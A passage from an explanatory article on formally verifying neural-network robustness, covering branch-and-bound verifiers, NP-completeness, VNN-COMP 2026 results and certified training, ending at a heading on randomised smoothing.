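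In optimisation, an inequality like this is called a cutting plane. It excludes impossible combinations of values that the relaxation allowed, while keeping every combination the network can produce. A solver can add cutting planes as it runs, choosing ones that exclude the impossible point that gives its current bound.

A large network has a vast number of possible neuron groups, and each inequality takes time to compute. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) limit the computation by choosing only two or three neurons from a single layer, those whose approximations seem to loosen the output bound most. They stop at three because their scheme has 4 ways of combining two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

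They added the method to a verifier called Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness questions about digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes for each. Marabou settled 202 questions with DeepPoly alone and 301 with the selected multi-neuron inequalities. With inequalities for nearly all the undecided neurons, it settled only 94, mostly because it ran out of time. On one of the six networks, however, the full set of inequalities settled all 36 questions and the selected ones settled 29. Tighter bounds help only if they save more time than they take to compute, and plain DeepPoly was faster on dozens of the easier questions.

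### Proof by cases

A verifier can also prove the property by dividing the problem. In the two-neuron network, it can split the interval at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on.

On the left, x is between −1 and 0. Both neurons are inactive, so y is exactly 0.6.

On the right, x is between 0 and 1. The first neuron is active, so ReLU(x) = x and the chord is no longer needed. The second neuron is still undecided, and its lower line gives

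y ≥ 0.6 − x + 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.6 − α + (2α − 1)x

With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the lower bound is 0.1. The two halves cover the whole interval and both have positive lower bounds, so y is positive for every x from −1 to 1. The bound of 0.1 can't be improved, because y equals 0.1 at x = 0.5. Splitting would not have been enough with interval arithmetic, which still gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the right half.

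The same idea works on any ReLU network. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. A verifier that keeps splitting will therefore eventually reach an answer, which makes it complete. But n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Exact methods differ mainly in how they avoid examining most of these combinations.

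### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value, then repairs variables that are outside their limits one at a time while keeping all the linear equations true. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, the value entering the ReLU and the value leaving it. It lets these values temporarily violate the ReLU function and repairs them later, alongside the variables that are outside their limits.

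The search is for a counterexample. Katz and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network that computes ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), asking whether an input v between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
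3. That neuron now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. The neuron's input must equal v, so v becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

Every condition now holds, and v = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without splitting on either neuron.

When no counterexample exists, repairs alone may repeat endlessly. Katz and colleagues therefore have Reluplex split on a neuron after repairing it five times. One branch assumes that the neuron is active and the other that it is inactive. Reluplex also tightens the limits on the variables as it searches, which can determine whether other neurons are active without a split. If the limits contradict each other, the current branch is impossible. If the program has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it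 can undo the last three at once without exploring their other branches.

This greatly reduced the work on networks with 300 ReLUs designed for aircraft collision avoidance, where splitting on about 10% of the neurons often decided all the others. The deepest chains of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 neurons, depending on the property. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the algorithm to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

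### Mixed-integer programming

Another exact approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each undecided neuron with four inequalities and a switch s that must be 0 or 1. With z entering the neuron and r leaving it, the inequalities are:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·s
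- r ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 0, the first and third inequalities force r to be 0, and the second then requires z to be 0 or less. If s = 1, the second and fourth force r to equal z, and the first then requires z to be 0 or more. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, so the optimiser can treat the network as a linear program with some whole-number variables.

Optimisers usually begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four inequalities back into the triangle. In the two-neuron network at x = 0.5, s = 0.75 allows r = 0.75, the same impossible value as before. The optimiser then rules out this impossible value by trying s = 0 and s = 1 separately.

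The limits l and u appear in the inequalities, so their tightness strongly affects how long verification takes. For one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, as some earlier encodings had done, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. This difference may help explain two results that seem to conflict. In Katz and colleagues' test of eight simple questions, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, which used a tighter encoding, was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on a different set of networks.

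An exact method also shows how often an attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists. Tjeng and colleagues measured the true robust accuracy of several digit classifiers by finding either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every test image. For one network at ε = 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, accuracy was 60.78% under the PGD attack, but the true robust accuracy was 51.02%. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.1, the figures were 95.89% and 95.62%, so PGD missed few adversarial examples.

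### Branch and bound

Many current verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole problem, and stop if it is positive.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and create two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0.
3. Compute a lower bound for each case, and close every case whose bound is positive.
4. Split the remaining cases again. If none remain, the property holds.

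If a case has no undecided neurons and its exact minimum is negative, the input that produces the minimum is a counterexample. A verifier that runs out of time can still report the lowest bound among its open and closed cases, which is a valid lower bound for the whole problem.

The conditions that define a case are called split constraints, and bound propagation has difficulty using them. In the two-neuron network, "the first neuron is inactive" means x < 0, so the verifier can shorten the interval. In a deep network, the value entering a neuron depends on many inputs in a complicated way, so no simple range of inputs matches the condition. Linear programs can include such conditions directly but are slow and run poorly on graphics processors. Earlier bound-propagation methods ran fast on those processors but could not make full use of the conditions.

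Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, includes these conditions in the lower-bound formula. If a case requires z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from the formula, where β is any number ≥ 0. Because z is not negative, the subtraction cannot raise the formula's value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. If a case requires z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

One of the four cases of the two-neuron network shows why subtracting something can help. Suppose that the first neuron is inactive and the second is active. The output would then be

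y = 0.6 + 2(x − 0.5) = 2x − 0.4

Over the full interval from −1 to 1, the lowest value of this formula is −2.4. But the second neuron is active only if x − 0.5 ≥ 0, so the verifier may subtract β(x − 0.5). With β = 2, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.6, which is enough to prove this case. No input actually falls in this case, since x cannot be both below 0 and at least 0.5. If the verifier uses both conditions and keeps increasing their multipliers, the bound rises without limit. A verifier that ignored the conditions could never finish the proof, because its bound here would stay at −2.4.

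The verifier uses gradients to tune β and the slopes α together, and any allowed values give a valid bound. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to three orders of magnitude faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs.

The order of the splits also affects the running time. A typical rule is to estimate how much each possible split would raise the bound and choose the one with the largest estimated increase. A more careful rule is to shortlist a few neurons and try splitting each one with a quick round of bound propagation before choosing.

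In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for ways to reduce computation along the path from the original problem to a closed case. They recorded the search trees that α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on Wang and colleagues' method, produced for five image classifiers. The trees had between 163 and 2,535 cases, depending on the network. The bound stayed the same or rose in at least 96.6% of the steps from a case to one of its sub-cases. It can occasionally fall because the verifier chooses new slopes after each split.

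Since the bound nearly always rises along a path, the verifier does not need to compute it at every step. Ren and colleagues jump ahead by splitting several neurons at once, then search back for the point where the bound turns positive. This cut the average verification time by 17–30% on 500 problems.

### Hard in theory, often manageable in practice

No refinement of these methods is likely to make every problem easy. Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that violates the property. A problem is in the class NP if someone with the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

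Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the hint, but had not shown that its numbers could always be written in a reasonable amount of space. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of active and inactive neurons instead. Once that pattern is fixed, solving a linear program quickly shows whether any counterexample produces it.

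The other half of the proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a ReLU neuron helps to compute

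1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

where each q is 1 if that alternative is satisfied and 0 if not. The result is 1 if at least one alternative is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied. A program that could quickly tell whether the network can reach that total could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The construction also has to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The original device for this did not work, since it accepted an input of 0.5. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

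ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also proved that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so avoiding depth does not avoid the difficulty. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however, the time needed grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks people want to verify are often far from it. Many neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout a small perturbation set, so they never need a split. Fixing one neuron's state can determine the states of others, some combinations of states contain no inputs, and a positive bound settles a case and every combination inside it. The two-neuron network has four combinations, of which three can occur, and the proof needed only two cases.

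Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the undecided neurons matter. All the networks in the table classify digits, ε is 0.1 throughout, and the figures are averages per image.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Undecided neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for verification | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| Small convolutional, trained for verification | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
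| Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The slowest network had only 500 neurons. It had slightly fewer undecided neurons than the largest network, but the verifier could not rule out any of the nine wrong digits before the main search began. For the largest network, it ruled out about seven.

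## How large and how realistic are the networks that can be verified?

Tjeng and colleagues' timings show that the number of neurons is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers that began in 2020, provides better evidence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers performed in July 2026.

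### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. To solve it, a verifier must prove the property or find a counterexample before the time runs out. Related instances form a benchmark, and the rules cap the total time for one benchmark at six hours. The organisers run every verifier on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses one of three equally priced machine types, so a team that wants a GPU gets fewer CPU cores.

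A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. The large penalty discourages guessing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark of 12 instances therefore counts as much as one of 1,080.

The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted to include. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. In 2025 it had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows the top three verifiers of 2026 and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier.

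| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Share of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. SuperSimple is the work of Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, who wanted to see how far basic techniques go. It runs a PGD attack, then tries bound propagation, and gives up if the bounds are too loose. It never splits a problem into cases. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Finding failures is thus the easier half of the job, and most of the proofs needed something more than bound propagation. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

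### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck, the runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which means a programmer tells an AI tool what to build and lets it write most of the code.

Bak's group also entered nnenum, a star-set verifier that had won the first competition in 2020. It solved 1,378 instances, fewer than half as many as Vibecheck. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and the group entered it in only about half the benchmarks.

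Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes and branch and bound. Its creators describe only the last component, a fast solver for graphics processors, as "maybe new". The result is therefore evidence that AI has made known methods much quicker to implement, at least for people who know the field well, but not that it has found a better way to verify networks. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck on these instances, but this doesn't prove that the program is sound.

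### Why parameter count misleads

The parameters of a network are its weights and the constants it adds to each sum. People usually state a network's size as its number of parameters, but this number says little about how hard the network is to verify. Here are six of the 24 benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
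| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network and did worst on some of the smallest.

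The number of inputs explains much of this. With five inputs, a verifier can halve each input's range and check the 32 resulting boxes separately, then split again where the bounds are still too loose. With 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes, so verifiers for image networks split on neurons instead. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so even the version with 67 million parameters is manageable. It also helps that many of their weights are zero.

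Some of the 18 properties for VGGNet16, which classifies ordinary photographs, allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 colour values to change. A large network can be easier to verify when one pixel may change than a small network when every pixel may change. Bound propagation subtracts ε Σ|aᵢ| from the bound, where the sum covers only the inputs that may change. If every coefficient aᵢ were 0.001 and ε were 1/255, changing one pixel would lower the bound by about 0.00001, and changing the whole image would lower it by 0.59. Each first-layer neuron also depends on only a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel leaves most of those neurons unchanged.

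Undecided neurons add difficulty even when the network computes the same function. A benchmark called ReluSplitter takes an existing network and rewrites it so that some neurons that were always active or always inactive become undecided. The outputs stay the same for every input. For instance, suppose that the value z entering a neuron lies between 1 and 3, so that ReLU(z) = z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

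also equals z, but both of its neurons are undecided. With a lower slope of 0.5, linear relaxation now gives the lower bound z − 0.5 where it used to give exactly z. SuperSimple solved 52 of the 120 instances in this benchmark, which includes some of the original networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all.

A larger ε makes more neurons undecided. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicts income from census data. It tried to prove that the network's prediction stays the same when a person's sensitive attribute changes and the other inputs move by up to ε. At ε = 0.01, the proof succeeded for 86% of people and took an average of 2.6 seconds each. At ε = 0.10, the share fell to 27% and the time rose to 99 seconds. The share may have fallen partly because the property was false for more people, but the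 rise in time shows that the work grows quickly even in a network this small.

How a network is trained can affect how hard it is to verify more than ε does. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 6.6% of the images undecided for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at ε = 2/255, but only 1.3% for a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 8/255. However, the second network classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84% for the first. Networks trained only against attacks, like the one Melis and colleagues tested, can be far harder to verify than either.

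### What a 94% solve rate means

The 94% figure does not mean that a verifier would settle 94% of questions about the networks that companies actually use.

Anyone may propose a benchmark for the competition, and the competitors vote on which ones enter the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, which together contain 1,006 instances. Bak's group proposed three more. This is natural in a small field, where the people who build verifiers also know which problems are interesting, but it means that the benchmarks reflect what verifiers can read and have some chance of solving. Teams may also tune their programs to each benchmark. An engineer with a new network would have to do that tuning without knowing what works.

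Nearly a third of the instances (1,080 of 3,373) come from one benchmark, SafeNLP. It concerns short sentences, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters each. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%, and SuperSimple's from 46% to 32%.

Benchmark proposers choose instances that fit the competition's time limit. Verifying the collision-avoidance properties originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds for each so that all 186 fit into six hours. Three verifiers now solve all of them, which is progress, but the time limit would have ruled out a benchmark on which every proof takes a day.

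Filtering can raise or lower the rate. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the proposers removed images that plain bound propagation could handle, which makes the remaining ones harder than average. The effect can be large. On Kaulen's six classifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of all 60,000 test images within 1,000 seconds each. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of these images, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out, and set an average limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of them on the same networks. The full test sets also contain many images that the networks mislabel even when unaltered, and those take almost no work to settle.

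α,β-CROWN failed on 209 instances in the regular track. Seven benchmarks of image networks account for 205 of these, and the small vision transformers alone account for 77. For networks that take a few physical measurements as input, the competition is close to running out of hard questions. For networks that take images, it is not.

Some of the networks are also simplified versions of the ones people use. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another benchmark is based on database tools that combined several networks in a tree, but it uses a single larger network because verifiers could not handle the step that switches between networks. In the MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns indoor robots, the network is plausible but the perturbation is tiny, with the camera moving by about a hundredth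 of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 MetaRoom instances.

VNN-COMP mostly treats a network as a standalone function. A related contest, ARCH-COMP, places networks inside a control loop, where each output affects the next input. Sasaki et al. describe the two contests as complementary.

### More memory and new kinds of network

One way to verify larger networks is to use more hardware. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing α,β-CROWN's bound propagation between two graphics processors.

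One method splits the network's weights and the coefficients in the bounds evenly between two processors. It was tested on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has over a billion weights. Memory use fell from 26.8 gigabytes on one processor to 13.5 on each of two. The bounds calculated for this network were not used to prove a safety property. The method also relies on interval arithmetic for some hidden layers. On a six-layer digit classifier, this moved the output bounds by more than 700, which makes them useless.

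In the other method, each processor stores half of the weights and assembles a full layer only when it needs one. This gives the same bounds as one processor, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to prove a robustness property of a CIFAR-100 residual network, but one processor could prove the same property with slightly less memory.

Weights take up little of the memory during branch and bound, because the verifier keeps a separate set of slopes for every case it is working on. For one digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once. Dividing the weights between processors saved no memory, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes.

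Other researchers have extended verification to more kinds of network while keeping the networks small. Tumlin and colleagues' NNV3 is a verifier based on star sets, and they present its results as demonstrations of feasibility:

- **Changed weights.** Storing weights with fewer digits introduces rounding errors. For a digit classifier with five hidden layers, they let every weight in one layer vary by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. They proved that the answer stays correct for 69 of 100 images. An earlier method managed 13.
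- **Video.** For a classifier of four-frame clips of digits, they proved robustness for 7 of 10 clips at ε = 3/255. The other three remained undecided.
- **Networks on graphs.** They verified limits on voltage for networks that model a power grid with 24 connection points, allowing small changes in the power at each point.

Tumlin and colleagues offered only a sampling-based probabilistic guarantee for TinyYOLO, a larger object detector. NNV3 does not yet handle attention, the central operation in the transformers used for language.

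### Transformers and language models

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU, which needs no approximation once the verifier has split on it. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and a product stays nonlinear however finely the verifier splits its range. For example, if a network multiplies p by 1 − p, with p between 0.4 and 0.6, the result always lies between 0.24 and 0.25, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives a range from 0.16 to 0.36. A transformer contains many such products in successive layers.

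The vision transformers in VNN-COMP show how far this limits verifiers. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each, and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs checking because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. This benchmark would be unlikely to expose a false proof, since its proposers had removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample.

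For text, the first problem is to define the perturbation set. Language models turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers usually let those numbers vary. SafeNLP uses several rephrasings of a whole sentence, computes an embedding of 30 numbers for each version and draws the smallest box around the results. The verifier must show that a classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. One of the two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 instances and found counterexamples for the other 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the much larger language model that produces the embeddings.

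Long texts also make verification harder, because the bounds can loosen with every word the model reads. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines models that read one word at a time and keep a running memory. The experiments change the embedding of one word and measure the largest ε that the verifier can certify. In two common types of recurrent network, interval bounds became useless as the distance from that word to the model's answer grew. Zonotopes did little better. At a distance of 1,024 words, the ε they certified was at least a tenth of that for an adjacent word in 24% of documents for one type and in none for the other. Architecture can matter more than text length, since interval bounds remained useful in two models that update each number in memory by multiplying it by a non-negative factor, which keeps the ranges from mixing.

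Several groups are now working on verifying language transformers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to language models and gives up completeness to handle larger ones. Duong, Le and Nguyen, from the group behind the verifier NeuralSAT, are developing *ZonoGPT* (2026), a method for enclosing the values inside large GPT-type models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method tries to certify that the model's most likely next word, or piece of a word, stays the same under a small perturbation. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 candidates, too many to bound individually, so the method bounds the leading ones closely and uses a cruder limit for the rest. At a perturbation size of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are weaker than VNN-COMP proofs because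 the method enlarges its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers checked only on samples. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. The researchers found no wrong certificates with a factor of 2, but that does not guarantee that the bounds hold for every input.

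## Can training or random sampling give guarantees for larger networks?

The verifiers described above all start from a trained network. Engineers who control the training can instead look for weights that make the proof easy. If they accept a small chance of error, they can also use random sampling, which works on any network they can run.

### Training on the bound

Certified training lowers a loss calculated from proved bounds, where adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images. For each training image, the program runs bound propagation over the perturbation set and gets a lower bound on the margin over every rival class. It then calculates the loss as if the margins really were that low. Written in terms of margins, cross-entropy is

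L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ))

where mⱼ is the margin over rival class j.

The traffic light has margins of 1.5 over green and 3.8 over amber, so its loss is 0.22. If an attack lowers the margins to 0.6 and 3.0, and interval arithmetic gives lower bounds of −0.5 and 2.0, the loss is 0.47 on the attacked picture and 1.02 from the bounds. The worst loss in the perturbation set lies between these two values, because the attack may miss the worst picture, while the bounds hold for every picture in the set. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacked picture, which may leave the true worst loss high, whereas certified training lowers the loss computed from the bounds, which the true worst loss can never exceed.

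The two-neuron network shows how this changes the weights. With c = 0.6, the network is safe, but its interval lower bound is −0.4. Halving the first neuron's weight gives y = 0.6 − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) and raises the bound to 0.1, so interval arithmetic proves safety without splitting. The change also moves y at x = 1 from 0.6 to 1.1. If 0.6 was the right answer there, the easier proof makes the network less accurate.

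Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues introduced training on interval bounds in 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the method needed a gradual start to keep training stable. Over hundreds of passes through the training images, ε grows from zero to its final value, while weight shifts from the ordinary loss to the loss computed from the bounds. A later method, CROWN-IBP, uses linear relaxation to bound the output more tightly, but gradually returns to plain intervals during training.

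### Why loose bounds train well

The loosest bounds, interval bounds, give the best networks, which seems odd. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their smoothness and continuity. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it works best if the bound also changes gradually. The common rule for linear relaxation picks a lower slope of either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump.

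The linear bound jumps at b = 0 if we replace the 0.5 inside the second neuron of the two-neuron network with an adjustable threshold b and keep c = 0.6. When b is just above zero, the rule gives slope 0 and the linear bound is −0.4. When b is just below zero, the rule gives slope 1 and the bound drops to about −1.4. The interval bound is −0.4 on both sides.

Looseness also matters less in training than in verification, because training can change the weights to remove it. That is why a fast relaxation lost so little on Salman and colleagues' network designed for verification. Intervals may not keep their advantage, since De Palma cites work suggesting that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more, and researchers are trying to make those relaxations easier to train with.

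### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training costs a lot of accuracy, since the overestimate can be far above the true worst case. Newer methods combine the bound with an attack. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced one called MTL-IBP, which takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − w)·L(attack) + w·L(bound)

With w = 0.1, the traffic light's loss is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.02, or about 0.52. CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the margins before calculating the loss, which gives 0.51. SABR finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds over a small box around it.

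A low mixed loss does not prove that a network is robust, because the loss may be below the true worst case. That proof has to come from a branch-and-bound verifier, run after training. De Palma also uses a "teacher" network of the same design that has had only adversarial training. The new network learns to match the teacher's internal values while a CC-IBP loss keeps it verifiable. At ε = 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

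### How much accuracy a proof costs

The table compares CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification with networks trained only against attacks. All except the RobustBench leader have the same basic seven-layer design.

| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | not reported | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
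| 2/255 | CC-IBP with a teacher | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | De Palma |
| 2/255 | The teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | De Palma |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | not reported | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP with a teacher | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | De Palma |
| 8/255 | The teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | De Palma |
| 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% | not reported | RobustBench |

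The teachers' certified accuracies cover only the first 500 test images because verifying such networks takes a long time. RobustBench doesn't rank CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. The leader of its ranking at a larger ε scores 73.71%, and should score at least that at 2/255, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

The columns separate wrong answers from right answers that the verifier could not prove. At ε = 8/255, De Palma's certified network mislabels about 45 of every 100 images before any change, and AutoAttack breaks another 19. The verifier proves 35 and leaves only one undecided, so even a perfect verifier would barely improve the result. A better verifier could help the teacher much more, because the teacher withstands AutoAttack on about 42 of every 100 images and the verifier proved none of those it tried. At ε = 2/255, both wrong and undecided answers lower the certified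 network's result, with 18 of every 100 images mislabeled before any change, 11 broken by AutoAttack and 6 undecided.

The RobustBench leader scores 37 points more under attack than De Palma's certified network, but most of that gap has little to do with proof. The certified network's teacher, which has the same small design, scores only 5 points more than it does under attack. The leader is far larger, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* identifies it as a WideResNet-94-16. Training for proof lowers accuracy more on unaltered images, where the certified network scores 23 points less than its teacher. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and *VanillaBench* found this even between networks of the same architecture.

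### Would a larger network help?

The six networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for VNN-COMP 2026 include wider versions of the standard design. At ε = 2/255, the wider network classified 85.37% of unaltered images correctly, more than the standard network, but its certified accuracy was lower, at 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the standard one. True robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust even though it is harder to verify.

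There is less doubt at ε = 8/255, where the wider network's true robust accuracy is at most 35.9%, hardly more than the standard network's certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, widening the network raised certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 27.81% to 28.35%.

These networks still need powerful verifiers. On the 60 instances that Kaulen selected from them for the competition, α,β-CROWN produced 27 proofs, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. The other verifiers, including SuperSimple, which relies on plain bound propagation, produced none. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying one group of MTL-IBP networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and identified the same networks as the best. The researchers recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time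 limits to get a few more proofs.

Certified training has improved much more for small perturbations than for large ones. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the older methods with an automated search and compared them with the newer ones. At ε = 2/255, plain interval training reached 55.99% certified accuracy and 69.18% clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 64.54% and 79.87%. At ε = 8/255, plain interval training reached 35.35% certified accuracy, almost the same as the 35.49% of the 2026 competition network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this perturbation size. Lipschitz networks, which are designed to limit how fast the output changes with the input, do better at this size.

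Published certified accuracies are probably too high to predict results on new images. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, the results were almost always worse. The proofs for the test images remain valid, but the network would be provably robust on a smaller share of new images.

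Accuracy falls further on harder tasks. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255. Certified training makes robustness proofs practical for networks that would otherwise be too difficult to verify, but these networks are still small and misclassify most difficult images.

### Randomised smoothing

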